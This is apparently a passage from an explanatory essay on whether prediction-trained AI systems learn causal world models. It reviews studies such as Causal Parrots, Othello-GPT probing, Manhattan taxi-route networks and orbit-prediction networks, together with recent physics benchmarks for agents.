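| A model of correlations | 35% | 44% | 22% |
| The true causal graph | 43% | 52% | 24% |
| CausalCompose | 50% | 55% | 39% |

CausalCompose, Song and Cai's own method, infers a graph from records of what followed earlier actions, without being given the true one. When the language model proposes an action, the method checks whether the action's requirements are met, predicts its result, and has the action revised if there is a problem. Afterwards it compares the prediction with what happened.

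The true causal graph barely helped on the household tasks. Agents that had it completed 57 of the 134 tasks, compared with 56 for agents with no world model. It helped much more on the retail tasks, but a version with causal structure and no predictions about interventions completed only 24% of them, fewer than an agent with no world model.

Song and Cai describe most of these results as diagnostic comparisons rather than precise rankings, and with 134 tasks, a gap of seven percentage points could be partly due to chance. CausalCompose also differs from the bare graph in several ways, so the predictions may not account for all of the improvement. For example, checking what an action requires would prevent some mistakes by itself.

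Still, the results fit the idea that an agent can have correct causal information without being able to use it. In another comparison on the customer-service tasks, agents with the true graph succeeded 45% of the time. This rose to 75% when the researchers highlighted the current goal and left the graph unchanged. An agent that has the graph but doesn't apply it is a little like the boy who could believe every fact about the wiring without seeing how those facts explained the fire.

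How much a causal graph helps also depends on what else the agent can learn from. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compared world models with and without such a graph, trained on matching data. When the models could observe everything, the graph itself made no difference to their errors in new conditions. It helped when they could observe only part of their surroundings, and when the layout changed.

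## Can a system trained only to predict learn how outcomes would change?

Song and Cai's agents chose their actions with a language model, which first learns only to predict text. Given the start of a document, it assigns a probability to each word that might come next, and training adjusts the numbers inside it so that the words that did come next become more probable. This looks like pure association, which can't settle what every intervention would do, by the causal hierarchy theorem. But the documents include lab reports, repair manuals and arguments about what went wrong, which contain many descriptions of what happens when someone changes something.

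### Reading about interventions

Suppose 100 people in the first town each pick a day at random, push the needle of their barometer down and write up what happened. About 20 will report a storm. A model that learns to predict these reports will put the probability of a storm at about 0.2 after the words "I pushed the needle down". If 100 people do the same in the second town, where the needle controls the cloud-seeding machine, about 80 will report a storm, even though the two towns' weather logs are identical.

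A model can learn the 0.2 by prediction because it is an ordinary conditional probability in the reports, and the same number is P(storm | do(needle low)) for the weather. The theorem still holds because it is about what we can conclude from watching the weather, and these reports come from people who interfered with the barometer.

The accuracy of what the model learns depends on the reports. If most writers, like the sailor, push the needle only when another instrument shows falling pressure, the model will learn too high a probability of a storm. People may also be more eager to write about the one time a storm came.

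### Causal parrots

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, call this a loophole in the theorem, and they think language models use it without understanding causes. Their main example is the fact that air gets colder with altitude. A scientist could infer this from measurements at many altitudes, with some assumptions about noise, whereas a language model can get it from an encyclopedia.

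They make the idea precise with a meta causal model, whose variables stand for facts about another causal model. For example, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates, probably because wealth increases both. Let W be a variable whose value is the causal graph for chocolate, laureates and wealth. Anyone who merely observes W can see that no arrow runs from chocolate to laureates and conclude that handing out chocolate would not produce more laureates.

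"Causal Parrots: Large Language Models May Talk Causality But Are Not Causal" conjectures that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the relevant causal fact was in its training data and repeating it reduced the training error. The paper calls such a model a "causal parrot". It would also repeat falsehoods, since its training data contains those too.

The researchers asked four models 20 questions about causal chains, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, got 45% right, although answering yes every time would have scored 75%. It got all 20 right once the prompt included a few worked examples. GPT-4 needed no examples, but an earlier version of the paper was already online, and the researchers suspect that GPT-4 had seen the questions in training.

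GPT-3 and GPT-4 were also asked six questions about made-up things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. GPT-3 got none right and GPT-4 got all six. Encyclopedias don't describe what made-up things cause, so GPT-4 had probably learned the general form of the inference. That form may be in the training data too, but if using it counts as "reciting", then reciting includes applying a general rule to new cases, as students do with rules they have read in a textbook.

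The conjecture remains untested. Zečević and colleagues accept that tracing a model's correct answers to particular facts in its training data would be infeasible, or at least extremely difficult. They are more persuasive in arguing that good scores may reflect only memory. Other researchers had reported that language models were good at picking out the cause in pairs such as altitude and temperature. Most people know which of these affects the other, so a model could have memorized the answer.

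### Learning to experiment without experimenting

Pearl has argued that a system that only fits observed data stays at the level of association, whatever its training objective. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues quote this argument and ask whether someone could become a scientist just by reading about past experiments.

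One experiment used a simulated system of five variables, A to E, with a new causal graph in every round. An expert program set each variable in turn, observed the effects, and then chose the intervention that would raise a target variable the most. A neural network learned to predict the expert's next action without acting itself. In every graph used for training, D had no influence on E, even indirectly.

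Then the network had to choose its own actions in graphs where D was an important cause of E. It came close to the best possible result, and its choices were closer to the best strategy than to strategies based on correlations. It could not have learned from the training data that D affects E. Instead, it had learned how to discover such effects by experimenting, and it did so during the test. It did worse when it could only observe during the test.

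Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a large language model trained only to predict text. In their game, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and one of these properties determined which object earned a reward. In the prompt's four example games, the reward depended on one of two properties and never on the third. Chinchilla then had to discover by experiment that the reward in a new game depended on the third property. It succeeded when the examples included explanations and reasoning, but not without them.

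This counts against the claim that a passive learner can only repeat causal facts. Lampinen and colleagues point out that experimental data in a scientific paper are still experimental for someone who only reads the paper. But their systems were small, the expert had already shown how to experiment, and they chose the prompts for Chinchilla partly by how well those prompts worked. Learning how to find out what an intervention does is also different from already knowing the answer, so a model that can't run the experiment still has to rely on what it has read.

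### Changing the rules

One way to see whether a model has memorised answers is to change the rules of a familiar task. In ordinary arithmetic, 35 + 48 is 83. In base 9, where the digits stop at 8 and "10" means nine, it is 84. Someone who only remembers common sums can't adjust to the new base, because that requires understanding how carrying works.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tried this on 11 tasks with models including GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM-2, according to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023). The models did substantially worse under the changed rules, although usually better than chance. The researchers also asked simpler questions to check that a model had understood the change. GPT-4 usually passed these checks and still did worse on the task, so misunderstanding the instructions can't fully explain the gap.

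The results suggest that the models' skill depended partly on the usual conditions. The models may still have had a general method, since most people would also make more mistakes in base 9 than in base 10. The tests are "counterfactual" only in a loose sense, because they change a convention rather than a cause. A model could add perfectly in every base without knowing what would happen if someone pushed a barometer needle.

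The models that failed were from 2023. A current model can write and run a short program to add in base 9, so we would now learn much less from the same test.

### Flipping a disc

Another approach is to look inside the network. In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the names of the squares played, such as E6, without the rules or a picture of the board.

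Othello-GPT's top prediction was a legal move 99.99% of the time. To check for memorisation, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to read the board from the activity inside Othello-GPT. At best, it got about 1.7% of the squares wrong, compared with about 26% for an untrained copy of Othello-GPT. But a successful probe only shows that the activity correlates with the board. Othello-GPT's moves might not depend on that information, just as the weather doesn't depend on the barometer's needle.

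So Li and colleagues changed the network's activity until the probe read one disc as the other colour, then let the network continue. The network processes its input in a series of layers, and the later ones partly restored the original colour, so they had to repeat the change in each. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for those the network had made before the change. On boards that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

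This is good evidence that Othello-GPT had an internal board and used it. The impossible boards matter most, because the network had never seen a game that reached one. In effect, it predicted which moves would be legal if a disc were the other colour.

Researchers disagree about how unified this internal board is. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) mentions work that found it fragmented, while *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) treats the Othello results as a sign that models learn rules rather than just memorise patterns. What a probe finds also depends on how researchers describe the board. Li and colleagues could not read the board well with a simple linear probe, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that such a probe works much better when discs are labelled as the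 current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white.

### Does the model have one map or many?

Even a very high share of legal moves may not show that a model tracks the state of a game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. Any column that isn't full is a legal choice. A program that picks a column at random, ignoring all previous moves, will suggest a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

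They therefore test whether a model's predictions all fit the same world. The model should treat the same turns as possible after any two routes that lead to the same street corner, and if two routes lead to different corners, it should treat some later sequence of turns as possible from only one of them.

To try this, they trained networks on directions for journeys between real taxi pick-up and drop-off points in Manhattan. Some networks learned from the shortest routes, some from the shortest routes after random changes to the lengths of the streets, and some from random wandering. All of them nearly always predicted a legal turn. Then the researchers forced detours, by replacing some of the network's turns with other legal turns picked at random:

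| What the network learned from | Valid routes with no detours | With 1% of turns replaced | With 50% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with altered street lengths | 96% | 52% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 99% | 99% | 97% |

The first network found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys, but a few unexpected turns were enough to make it go wrong. When the researchers drew the map that best fitted a network's directions, the map had impossible streets and needed flyovers to join them. Even the network trained on random wandering produced a map like this, and it scored only 0.50 out of 1 for treating two routes to the same place alike. The researchers also added random errors to correct directions at the same rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so a few mistakes by a network with a correct map couldn't explain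 the impossible streets.

The difference between the networks makes sense if we think of a turn as an intervention. In the data on shortest routes, every turn leads towards the destination, so the network gets no examples of what follows a wrong one. Random wandering is more like a randomised trial, because the choice of turn doesn't depend on where the traveller wants to go. The third network also had far more data than the first, but this probably isn't the whole explanation. The second network had ten times as much data as the first and was as large as the third, but it handled detours just as badly as the first.

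The same pattern appears in Othello. By Vafa and colleagues' tests, the network trained on random games had a fairly coherent model of the board, while the one trained on championship games did not. The championship network had far fewer games to learn from, so the cause is again uncertain. Such scores also depend on how low a move's probability must be before the move counts as ruled out. Vafa and colleagues set the cut-off at 1%, and *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* proposes a method that avoids such cut-offs.

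### Kepler's ellipse and Newton's law

The orbits of planets show more clearly what a successful predictor can lack. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and if we know a planet's ellipse we can work out where it will be next month. Newton's law gives the force that keeps it there:

F = Gm<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub> / r²,

where m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Now imagine that the sun's mass suddenly doubled while a planet was moving round it in a circle once every 365 days. Someone who only knew the planet's old path would have no reason to expect a different one. From Newton's laws we can calculate that the planet would swing in to a third of its former distance and back out again, once every 141 days or so.

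Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further on some examples of the force on a planet, so that it could predict the remaining forces. This should have been easy if the network had been using something like Newton's law.

The network predicted forces poorly. The researchers looked for the formula that best described its predictions in each of five sets of solar systems, and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and did not include distance. When they applied the same procedure to a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law every time.

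These tests show which regularities a network draws on when it learns a new task. Vafa and colleagues also found that networks trained on Othello often reproduced the board incorrectly, but with errors that left the same moves legal. Such a network keeps the distinctions that help it predict the next move. This resembles the result that an agent needn't remember differences between environments that call for the same actions.

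### Why the network learned ellipses

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the orbit network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own arbitrary code, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were close together, and it never learned this well. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added some noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

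When the new network received the last 100 positions as input, it learned ellipses. Its internal activity matched the size and shape of the orbit almost perfectly (R² = 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match) but matched the force less well, at about 0.9. When it received only the last two positions, the match with the force rose to 0.999 and the match with the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

We can see why from a standard approximation. If Δt is the time between observations, the next position is roughly

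r<sub>next</sub> = 2r<sub>now</sub> − r<sub>before</sub> + aΔt²,

where a is the acceleration due to the sun's gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it. Two positions aren't enough to fit an ellipse without using the physics, but they are enough for this formula, so a network that gets only two has to work out something like the acceleration.

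So a network can learn about forces from prediction alone. But the networks given a longer history predicted better, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy would therefore have favoured the ellipse over the force. The network learned the force because the researchers restricted it, and they chose that restriction because they already knew Newton's physics.

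Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that represents forces would perform better in situations unlike its training data. All their planets orbited suns of the same mass, so a network could represent the force in that one case and still make wrong predictions for a heavier sun.

### Three levels of understanding

Some philosophers think evidence from inside networks can help settle what models understand. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that understanding means grasping how things are connected. They distinguish three levels:

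- At the conceptual level, a model connects different descriptions of the same thing. Researchers found a pattern of activity in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When they forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model said that it was the bridge.
- At the level of the state of the world, a model connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
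- At the level of principles, a model replaces many memorised facts with a compact mechanism that connects them.

Their best evidence for the last level is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. After much more training, it suddenly gets the new ones right, usually while becoming simpler inside. Ned Block's machine, which looks up every reply in a table, could never do this.

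Beckmann and Queloz also caution that a model that has learned a principle may still use memorised phrases and crude rules of thumb. It may use several of these mechanisms at once, which they consider an important difference from human thinking. We therefore can't tell from a correct answer which mechanism produced it, or whether the model will use the same one next time. Researchers still debate how reliably their tools identify the concepts a model uses.

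Their levels don't always match how well a system can answer counterfactual questions. An ellipse is a compact principle that connects thousands of observations, so the network that learned ellipses arguably reaches the highest level. But it would have no basis for saying how the orbits would change if the sun were heavier. A principle helps with such questions when it describes what depends on what, and a compact principle may not do that.

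### What current models can do

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three leading language models of 2025: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions along a planet's path, with the strength of the force on the planet given at 10 of them, and had to fill in the rest without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor, and the formulas that best fit them were not Newton's law. The models' training data certainly included Newton's law, so they had failed to recognise that it applied.

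By 2026, researchers were testing AI agents on much larger tasks. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) tests how well agents solve theoretical physics problems on their own, and *FrontierPhysics* (2026) has them carry out physics research from start to finish.

A calculation in physics often answers a what-if question, such as how a particle would move if a field were stronger. A model that solves such a problem when the answer isn't in its training data can't be reciting that answer. If the causal parrots conjecture means that models can give only causal answers they have already seen, any such success would count against it. Success would not rule out a weaker version, in which models learn general laws and methods from text and apply them to new cases, but most physicists also learned Newton's laws that way.

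Such calculations don't test everything that the orbits did, because a well-defined problem specifies what to calculate, whereas the 2025 models had to recognize that the numbers were forces without being told. Outside physics, a question may come with no equations and no agreement on what to hold fixed. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) examines how counterfactual reasoning breaks down in language models, and cites other recent work on whether models' judgments about policies depend on how intuitive the answer is. A model may therefore calculate accurately what a stronger field would do but be less reliable about what would have happened without a tax cut.

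### Trial and feedback

We can't tell from current models' abilities what prediction alone teaches, because developers now train models further after they learn to predict text, by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding what works. Othello-GPT, the taxi and orbit networks, and Chinchilla are better evidence about prediction because none of them had this later training.

Imitation encourages a model to treat its own choices as evidence about the world, an error that feedback can correct. Suppose a doctor prescribes a strong drug only to patients who look very ill, and the records don't say how the patients looked. A model trained to continue these records will learn that the words "prescribe the strong drug" go with a high risk of death. If the model then writes those words itself, it will predict a high risk for this patient too. But it hasn't seen the patient, so its choice is not evidence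 of how ill the patient is.

Lampinen and colleagues discuss earlier work by Ortega and others showing that expert demonstrations alone are not generally enough to solve this problem. If the model instead makes the choice itself and observes the result, the doctor's hidden reasons no longer affect the data. Lampinen and colleagues therefore expect models trained this way to reason better about causes than models that only predict.

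Models can also intervene while they work. In the *FrontierPhysics* tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting worked for about 1.7 hours and made an average of 194 tool calls, which are requests to run a program or use other software. An agent that changes one line of a simulation and reruns it is doing an experiment, so it doesn't have to rely on having read about a similar one.

An agent can answer a counterfactual question about a computer program directly by rerunning it. If a simulation crashes, the agent can restore the simulation's earlier state, including its random numbers, change one thing and see whether it still crashes. Doctors can't rerun the case of a patient who took a treatment and died to see whether the patient would have lived without it.
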